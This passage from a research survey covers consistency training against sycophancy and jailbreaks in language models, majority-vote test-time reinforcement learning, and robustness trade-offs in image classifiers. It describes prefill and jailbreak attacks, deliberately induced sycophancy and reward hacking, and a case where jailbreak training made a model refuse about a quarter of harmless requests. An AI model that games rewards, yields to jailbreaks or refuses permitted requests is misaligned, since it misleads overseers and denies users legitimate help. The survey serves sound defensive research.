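| Preference training | 73.0% | 89.6% | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| Answers from an older model | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |

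Preference training uses the same pairs but teaches the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its current answer to the altered one.

Gemini was already fairly resistant to sycophancy, which left little to gain. On Gemma 3 27B, matching the answer raised resistance from 67.8% to 79.5%, and matching activations raised it to 80.1%. MMLU accuracy also rose by one or two points. Against jailbreaks, matching the answer was far more effective than matching activations on both models, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. These requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The test used only 105 of them, so the true share Gemini would answer could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce such refusals, but did not test this.

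Matching answers and matching activations change the model in different ways. In a test on Gemma 3 4B, matching answers moved the activations for clean and altered prompts further apart, while matching activations hardly reduced the loss on the answer. On Gemini, using both methods worked about as well against jailbreaks as matching answers alone.

### Why the answers should come from the current model

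A developer could save work by reusing answers that an older model gave to the clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues call such answers stale and point out that they may follow guidelines the developer has since changed and may be worse than the current model's own answers.

The second problem can be serious, probably because of which tokens contribute to the loss. When the target is the model's own answer, most of the loss comes from the few tokens that the alteration affected. An older model's answer also contains reasoning, wording and mistakes that the current model would not produce. Each of these unlikely tokens adds to the loss, so training changes much that is unrelated to the user's opinion.

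Training Gemini on stale answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered its MMLU accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. The jailbreak results, where the stale answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older, were mixed. The trained model answered more harmless requests than one trained on fresh answers, but its MMLU accuracy was half a point lower. Irpan and colleagues suggest that a gap of one generation may be too small to do much damage. GPT-3.5-Turbo also came from another company, so its different style may have contributed to the large drop.

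### Matching other parts of the network

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried matching each part with its own loss. One loss compares the feed-forward part's internal values, and the other compares the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They trained only small modules added to the attention part.

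They trained five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on 4,000 sycophancy prompts, and trained separate versions to resist jailbreaks. They measured sycophancy by how much more often a model picks a wrong option when the user suggests it. The table shows how much of this effect remained after training, and the average success rate of jailbreaks on one test set.

| What the training matches | Effect left, new kinds of cue | Effect left, MMLU | Successful jailbreaks |
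|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Answer | 78% | 95% | 36% |
| Residual stream | 4% | 3% | unclear |
| Feed-forward values | 19% | 10% | 37% |
| Attention weights | 1.9% | 8.5% | 27% |

One entry is unclear because the paper gives a figure for it but also says the method was not part of the jailbreak tests. MMLU accuracy without suggestions stayed within two points of the original for every model and method.

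Matching internal values nearly eliminated this form of sycophancy but helped much less on another sycophancy benchmark, where the average rate fell from 90% to between 78% and 84% (50% means no sycophancy). Matching attention weights halved the success rate of jailbreaks on both Gemma models but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training.

Matching the answer barely helped in this study, even on Gemma 3 27B, where Irpan and colleagues had seen a gain of almost 12 points. They had tuned the step size separately for each method and trained the attention layers directly. Such differences in training set-up could explain the different results, so neither study establishes which method is best for reducing sycophancy.

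The choice of target matters more when the alteration comes after the prompt. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from them. The model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so these words don't affect how it processes the prompt. A loss that compares internal values over the prompt is therefore zero from the start, and training on it doesn't change the model. In tests on two models, training the model to match the answer instead removed the attack's effect completely.

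Training a model to be consistent in one respect can also make it less safe in another. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 on a scale of 0 to 10, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

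### Training on the model's answers to altered prompts

In the methods above that match the answer, the trainer records the targets once, before training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that models tend to memorise the wording of such targets. In their on-policy method, the model in training answers the altered prompt itself, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token of that answer while reading the clean prompt. The score for a token is

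*δ* = log *p*(token | altered prompt) − log *p*₀(token | clean prompt)

where *p* is the probability from the model in training and *p*₀ is that from the frozen copy. Training lowers the average of *δ*.

Suppose the model now gives "A" a probability of 0.70 on the altered arithmetic question, while the frozen copy gives it 0.05 on the clean one. If the model writes "A", *δ* is ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.64, and training makes "A" less likely. If it writes "B", which the model gives 0.30 and the frozen copy 0.95, *δ* is ln(0.30/0.95) = −1.15, and training makes "B" more likely. The average of *δ*, weighted by the model's current probabilities, is 1.50. It reaches zero only when the model and the frozen copy give the same probabilities.

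For sycophancy, Han and colleagues used 14,222 altered prompts based on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often each model picked the wrong option the user had suggested.

| Model | Untrained | Recorded answers | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |

Most of the wrong answers that remain after on-policy training are ordinary errors. Qwen3-8B, for example, picked the same wrong options about 6% of the time when nobody suggested them.

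For jailbreaks, they trained on 100 harmful requests, then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. The next table shows each attacker's success rate alongside scores on difficult science questions (GPQA), mathematics (MATH-500) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
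| Qwen3-4B, recorded answers | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, recorded answers | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, recorded answers | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
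| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives lower success rates for the attacker against recorded answers, about 12% and 4% for the two Qwen models. On-policy training does better on those models with either set of figures.

The title's "minimal capability degradation" does not fit all of these results. After on-policy training, Qwen3-8B lost about 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 points on IFEval. The comparison also favours the on-policy method, because the runs with recorded answers used steps ten times as large and repeated the same refusals for five to nine epochs. Irpan and colleagues trained for only one epoch and saw no such collapse. On-policy training also did better in the sycophancy experiments, where gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points with recorded answers and at most about 7 with the on-policy method.

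### When the clean answer is wrong

All these methods assume that the model behaves well on clean prompts. This assumption fails in one of the training examples that Han and colleagues print. The question asks what a lighter object hue can lead to, and the original model picks option D when the user hasn't suggested an answer. In the altered prompt, the user suggests D. The dataset is meant to contain only wrong suggestions, so D is wrong by the dataset's own labels, and the example trains the model to agree with a mistake.

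Africa and Mani (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in controlled ways and then applied consistency training. In models that were already sycophantic, matching the answer raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 10.0 points, and matching activations raised it by 18.8. The second result is more reliable, since sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs, compared with seven of 20 for matching the answer. Africa and Mani explain that these models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, whereas Irpan and colleagues started from models that usually answered clean prompts well.

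The same training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The rate fell by 48.5 points when the training matched answers and by 55.2 points when it matched activations. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across prompts, such as agreeing with the user, and weakens behaviour that varies, such as looking for a loophole in a particular test. They induced all of these faults artificially, so natural ones may respond differently.

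A trainer can reduce the risk by checking the model's answers to the clean prompts before training on them. Irpan and colleagues did this for jailbreaks by keeping only requests that the model refused when no jailbreak was added. Checking factual answers is harder because it requires the labels that consistency training is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Majority vote as a reward

Consistency training needs a clean prompt that the model handles better than the altered one. A difficult mathematics question has no such version, so the trainer can instead sample many answers to the same question and treat the most common one as a pseudo-label.

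*TTRL* (2025) combines this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward:

1. Sample several answers to an unlabelled question.
2. Find the most common final answer.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample with that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model to increase the average reward, and repeat.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places such methods between two older approaches. Sampling more answers improves a prediction without changing the model, while training on the result makes the improvement last.

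Mehrish (2026), in *CoRE*, measured an average improvement of 20.4 points over 42 combinations of model and benchmark. According to *TTRL*, the trained model can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote, and almost as accurate as a model trained on the same questions with true answers. This is possible because the votes improve as the model does. However, these methods train the model on the test questions, so the scores do not measure its accuracy on new ones.

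### When the majority is wrong

Whether voting helps depends on how often a single answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers. With enough samples, the majority is right if the chance that a single answer is correct is above one half, and wrong if it is below. The table shows the probability that the majority is right for different numbers of independent samples.

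| Chance that one answer is right | 1 sample | 5 samples | 15 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 79% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 21% | 2% |

More samples therefore make a bad pseudo-label more certain. When there are many possible answers, the correct one only needs to be the most common. If it appears 30% of the time and seven wrong answers appear 10% of the time each, it will usually be chosen as the pseudo-label. Mistakes do the most harm when many of them are the same, as with the sketches of horses earlier.

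Suppose a model is asked how a price changes if it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The correct answer is "4% lower", but the model might answer "no change" in six of ten samples and "4% lower" in the other four. The six wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the four correct ones get 0. If each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, the share of wrong answers rises from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. The average reward also rises, so someone who watches only the reward would think the model was improving.

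*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that earlier methods treated wrong pseudo-labels as a problem that stays constant, although it can get worse during training. In the example, after three rounds, a group of ten samples has about a 45% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case a better voting rule cannot help.

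### Long training and unfamiliar questions

The reward measures agreement, which a model can increase without becoming more accurate. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) warns that long training can end up rewarding agreement on wrong answers. This resembles the collapse of classifiers under entropy minimisation.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training on rewards that come from the model itself succeeds early and then collapses. It attributes both the success and the collapse to sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured. Small datasets prevented collapse, so brief adaptation to a limited set of questions is safer than long training on a large one.

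The same study found that wrong majority votes can still improve reasoning. One possible reason is that the vote also withholds rewards from other wrong answers. If 30% of samples give the winning wrong answer, 20% give the correct one and 50% give various other wrong answers, that last 50% still correctly receive no reward.

Unfamiliar questions are riskier because the model is less likely to favour the correct answer at the start. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that on complex tasks, the majority may reflect a systematic bias, and that voting discards correct answers in the minority. Several methods from 2026 try to make the reward more reliable:

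- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions, and also uses negative labels to rule out answers.
- Mehrish's method compares the samples' reasoning and confidence as well as their final answers, so a coherent minority can outweigh a larger group.
- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with external tools before rewarding them.

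Mehrish's method raised the average gain only from 20.4 to 21.7 points, though it beat the plain vote by up to 7.5 points where the samples disagreed more. It still relies entirely on the model's own output, so it does not protect against a mistake the model makes confidently and with similar reasoning each time. A tool can catch such a mistake if it can check the answer, as with a calculation.

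## The cost in clean accuracy

Developers often report that a method makes models robust without harming clean accuracy, or even while raising it. Such claims depend on the baseline. Robust self-training, in which a teacher labels clean images before the trainer perturbs them, reached 89.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. That can count as a gain or a loss:

| Baseline | Clean accuracy of baseline | Difference |
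|---|---|---|
| TRADES (robust training), labelled images only | 84.9% | +4.8 points |
| Ordinary training, labelled images only | 95.2% | −5.5 points |
| Ordinary self-training, same unlabelled images | 96.4% | −6.7 points |

The first and last baselines come from Carmon and colleagues, and the middle one from Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. The comparison with TRADES shows what the unlabelled images added to a method that was already robust. The comparison with ordinary self-training shows how much robust training lowered clean accuracy, because both models learned from the same images. The robust model has the higher overall accuracy only if more than about 10% of the images are adversarial, by the calculation used earlier for the two modes of a vision transformer.

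### VanillaBench

VanillaBench (Bunzel, July 2026) provides ordinary baselines for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Three of its four groups limit how far a perturbation may change each colour value. The fourth limits the perturbation's total size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5.

The table gives the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust models and several kinds of ordinary model. The best and median models come from public leaderboards.

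| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, total size 0.5 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of robust models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.5% | 91.8% | 66.6% | 73.1% |
| Mean robust accuracy | 53.4% | 76.4% | 32.1% | 46.7% |
| Gap to best ordinary model | 12.0 | 7.7 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| Gap to best up to the same year | 11.9 | 7.7 | 29.4 | 17.8 |
| Gap to median of the top ten | 11.8 | 7.5 | 27.2 | 16.7 |
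| Gap to median ordinary model | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.3 | 9.5 |
| Gap to matched architecture | 7.6 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| Same, exact matches only | 7.9 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| Gap to best, ten most robust models | 5.9 | 5.7 | 21.2 | 13.1 |

Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training. The best ordinary model is a more useful baseline for someone who can deploy any model. The median is harder to interpret because the ImageNet leaderboard includes models trained on only a few examples per class, with accuracies as low as 38.1%.

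A gap of a few points in clean accuracy can mean many times more errors. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, about thirteen times the best ordinary model's 0.5%. The gaps have narrowed, though. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 trailed the best ordinary model of the time by 25 points on average, and those from 2024 by less than 14.

VanillaBench's newest robust models date from 2024. Only 90 of its 184 architecture matches are exact, and the other 94 use a related network. For example, it compares the very large WideResNet-70-16 with a smaller relative that scores 95.3% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably do better, so the true gap is probably larger. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models at 8/255 learned from additional data, which can hide part of the accuracy lost to robustness. All the ImageNet matches are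 exact, so the ImageNet gap of 8.5 points is the most reliable of the matched figures.

The matched baseline for CIFAR-100 looks wrong. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with 75.1% clean accuracy, is 20.2 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.3%, which is the related network's score on CIFAR-10. A similar network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap about 6 points. The average gap for exact matches, 14.0 points, is safer to use than the 17.5-point average for all matches.

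Some figure captions also contradict the tables, which are the source of the numbers above. One caption puts every CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, although the average in the table is 87.5%. Bunzel's description of the gap as "universally negative" is true for the leaderboard baselines but not for the matched architectures, which two models beat by 0.4 points.

### Two parts of robust error

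Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

This resembles the inequality from Zhai and colleagues, but boundary error counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly until a permitted perturbation moves them across its decision boundary, so the two parts add up exactly. Applied to the CIFAR-10 results above, the formula gives:

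| Model | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 15.1% | 29.5% | 44.6% |
| Robust self-training | 10.3% | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 3.6% | 96.4% | 100% |

Unlabelled images lowered robust error by 7.1 points, of which 4.8 came from fewer mistakes on clean images. Better clean accuracy therefore helps robustness too. A trade-off arises when moving the decision boundary away from some inputs puts others on the wrong side. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

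### The argument that the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, which equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features, which are noisy numbers weakly correlated with the class.

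Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign predicts the class correctly 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on this average because it is more accurate than the strong feature.

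An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 turns a mean of +0.03 into −0.03, and the average then points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No cleverer combination of the features avoids the problem. Take a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. In 5 of every 100 inputs, the strong feature is misleading. The classifier can get at most one of these five wrong, so it must side with the weak features in at least four fifths of such conflicts. The attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95 inputs by reversing their weak features. The classifier then gets at most a fifth of them right, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a classifier with a clean error of *δ* has

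robust accuracy ≤ *δ* · *p*/(1 − *p*)

When *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. This limit holds for every classifier, so more training data cannot remove it.

It is less clear whether photographs resemble this problem. People can recognise a slightly perturbed cat as easily as a clean one, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current models may depend on such features and lose accuracy when trained not to use them. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle and links it to the features that models learn.

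### The argument that there is too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues show that robust training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. Their explanation is that a model with many parameters can fit a small training set in many ways, and adding perturbed samples can lead training to a solution with lower clean accuracy.

Their simplest example is a linear model with three weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose correct answer is 1. Many sets of weights fit this sample. If training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, the learned weights are (0, 0, 1), and only the first is wrong.

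We now add the input (1, 1, 0). Its correct answer is also 1, as it would be for a perturbed copy of the first input. The smallest weights that fit both samples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right before, is now wrong.

Whether the model as a whole has improved depends on the inputs it will meet. If the input numbers are uncorrelated and average zero, the clean error is

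*v*₁ · (error in weight 1)² + *v*₂ · (error in weight 2)²

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the first two input numbers. If both variances are 1, the extra sample lowers the error from 1 to 0.5. If *v*₂ is 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the extra sample was correctly labelled.

Unlabelled inputs help because they reveal these variances. Robust self-training fits both samples while keeping the new model's predictions on the unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the original model's. Changing the second weight would alter the predictions most, so that weight changes little. The resulting weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), and the error falls to 0.09.

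Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression in general, robust self-training never raises the clean error above the original model's and makes the robust error equal to the clean error. The proof assumes noiseless labels, unlimited unlabelled inputs and perturbations that never change the correct answer.

The CIFAR-10 experiments support the explanation only in part. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training, first on labelled images alone and then with robust self-training on the 500,000 unlabelled images from Carmon and colleagues. The second manipulation combines rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image.

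| Manipulation and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations of 8/255, clean accuracy | 95.2% | 87.3% | 91.8% |
| Perturbations of 8/255, robust accuracy | 0.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| Rotations and shifts, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| Rotations and shifts, robust accuracy | 0.2% | 73.9% | 75.1% |

For perturbations of 8/255, adding unlabelled images recovered more than half of the lost clean accuracy. For rotations and shifts, robust training slightly improved clean accuracy. With perturbations much smaller than 8/255, robust self-training beat ordinary training on clean images at every training-set size tested. But ordinary training had no unlabelled images in these comparisons, so they do not show that a model can be made robust without losing clean accuracy. Ordinary self-training would be a fairer baseline,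 and at 8/255 its clean accuracy is still 4.6 points higher than that of robust self-training.

The two groups also found opposite trends as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank, and they infer that it might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could help clean accuracy when data was scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but began to hurt it with more data.

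Both trends could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a separate theoretical study in which the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero if the attacks are weak. The gap remains if the attacks are strong enough to change the correct answer. That study tested its predictions only in simulations, so it does not show which case applies to photographs.

### Corruptions need much less robustness

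The cost in clean accuracy can be close to zero for noise, blur and fog. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) compared several training methods with a ResNet-18. None of the methods in the table trained on the test corruptions.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% |
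| AdvProp (separate normalisation layers) | 94.7% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 per colour value | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, total size limited | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| AugMix with a consistency loss | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| The same, plus perturbed internal layers | 94.8% | 89.6% |

AdvProp, which uses separate normalisation layers, gave almost the same accuracy on corrupted images as ordinary adversarial training, so these layers were not necessary for that gain. However, the separate layers did preserve more clean accuracy. AdvProp lost 0.4 points compared with standard training, while adversarial training at 1/255 lost 1.8.

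AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, did better on both measures. With a consistency loss, it raised accuracy by 14 points on corrupted images and lowered it by only 0.1 points on clean images.

Training for strong adversarial robustness works less well on corrupted images. When Kireev and colleagues raised the perturbation size from 1/255 to 8/255, accuracy on these images fell from 82.7% to 73.8%, slightly below that of ordinary training. They attribute the drop to lower clean accuracy, because a model that makes more mistakes on clear photographs also makes more on foggy ones. Adversarial robustness rankings are therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for bad weather.

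The gains from adversarial training were much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training with a limit on the total size of the perturbation raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 86.3%. AugMix with the consistency loss reached 59.3% on corrupted images and raised clean accuracy to 88.4%, so a trainer who expects only accidental damage may not have to give up any clean accuracy.

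### Changing how models train near the boundary

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy during adversarial training. They studied images that a model classifies correctly but can misclassify under an attack a tenth of the usual strength. Training on weaker perturbations of these borderline images hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations of all the other images made the model much less robust.

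They conclude that full-strength perturbations of borderline images complicate the decision boundary without adding robustness. Their method makes two changes:

1. It uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for borderline images.
2. It makes two altered versions of each image, perturbs both, and blends them. The model has to give the blend an answer that matches the same blend of its answers to the two unperturbed versions.

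As the perturbed image moves gradually away from the original, the model's internal representation should also change gradually, instead of staying fixed until the boundary and then changing abruptly.

The gains on CIFAR-10 are small. With a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy was 87.54%, compared with 87.49% for standard adversarial training, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.76%, compared with 50.96%. A ResNet-18 improved by 0.8 points on clean images and 1.2 under attack.

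Wang and colleagues say the method reconciles accuracy with robustness, but their main comparisons include only robust models. Bunzel lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at 96.0% clean accuracy, about 8.5 points higher than the method.

### Changing a model after training

Two other methods start from finished models. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) freeze a robust network and remove small variations from its internal values. They measure the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the training set, then replace any value within a chosen fraction of a standard deviation from the mean with the mean itself. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fraction is 0.2, every value between 1.8 and 2.2 becomes 2. These variations contribute little to correct answers, but an attacker can combine many of them.

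Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine a robust classifier with a more accurate ordinary one by averaging their class probabilities:

mixture = (1 − *α*) · ordinary + *α* · robust

where *α* is at least one half. The ordinary classifier is often very confident when an attack has fooled it, so the method ignores its confidence and gives its chosen class a probability of 1. The robust classifier tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. It therefore overrules the ordinary one only when its first choice leads by a large enough margin.

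Suppose the robust classifier has weight *α* = 0.6 and the ordinary one gives "dog" probability 1. If the robust one gives "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.05, the mixture gives "cat" 0.54 and "dog" 0.43, so "cat" wins. If the robust one gives "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.40, the mixture gives "cat" 0.30 and "dog" 0.64. A further adjustment with three parameters widens the gap between the robust classifier's confident and unconfident answers. The mixture thus selects between the classifiers' answers automatically for each image, whereas the vision transformer's user had to choose between its two modes.

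The table shows accuracy before and after each method. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet, with an adapted version of AutoAttack for the mixture. The two methods start from different robust models on CIFAR-10.

| Method and dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% → 93.6% | 73.7% → 75.3% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 75.2% → 75.2% | 42.7% → 44.8% |
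| MeanSparse, ImageNet | 78.9% → 78.9% | 59.6% → 62.1% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% → 95.2% | 71.1% → 69.7% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-100 | 75.2% → 83.1% | 42.7% → 41.8% |
| MixedNUTS, ImageNet | 78.9% → 81.5% | 59.6% → 58.5% |

MeanSparse adds robustness with almost no further loss of clean accuracy, but it inherits the clean-accuracy gap of the robust model it starts from and does not help ordinary models. Gradient attacks can overstate its robustness, because it replaces a range of values with a constant, which hides the gradient from the attacker. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this, and also tested attacks that don't use gradients and one designed for MeanSparse. The attack designed for MeanSparse lowered robust accuracy slightly, but the model remained more robust than the original.

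MixedNUTS recovers more clean accuracy, most of all on CIFAR-100, where it gained 7.9 points and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its 4.3-point gap to the best ordinary model is the smallest of any robust model in VanillaBench at 8/255. Part of its advantage comes from the additional images used to train the ordinary classifiers that Bai and colleagues chose. MixedNUTS requires running two networks, though this can add as little as 25% more computation.
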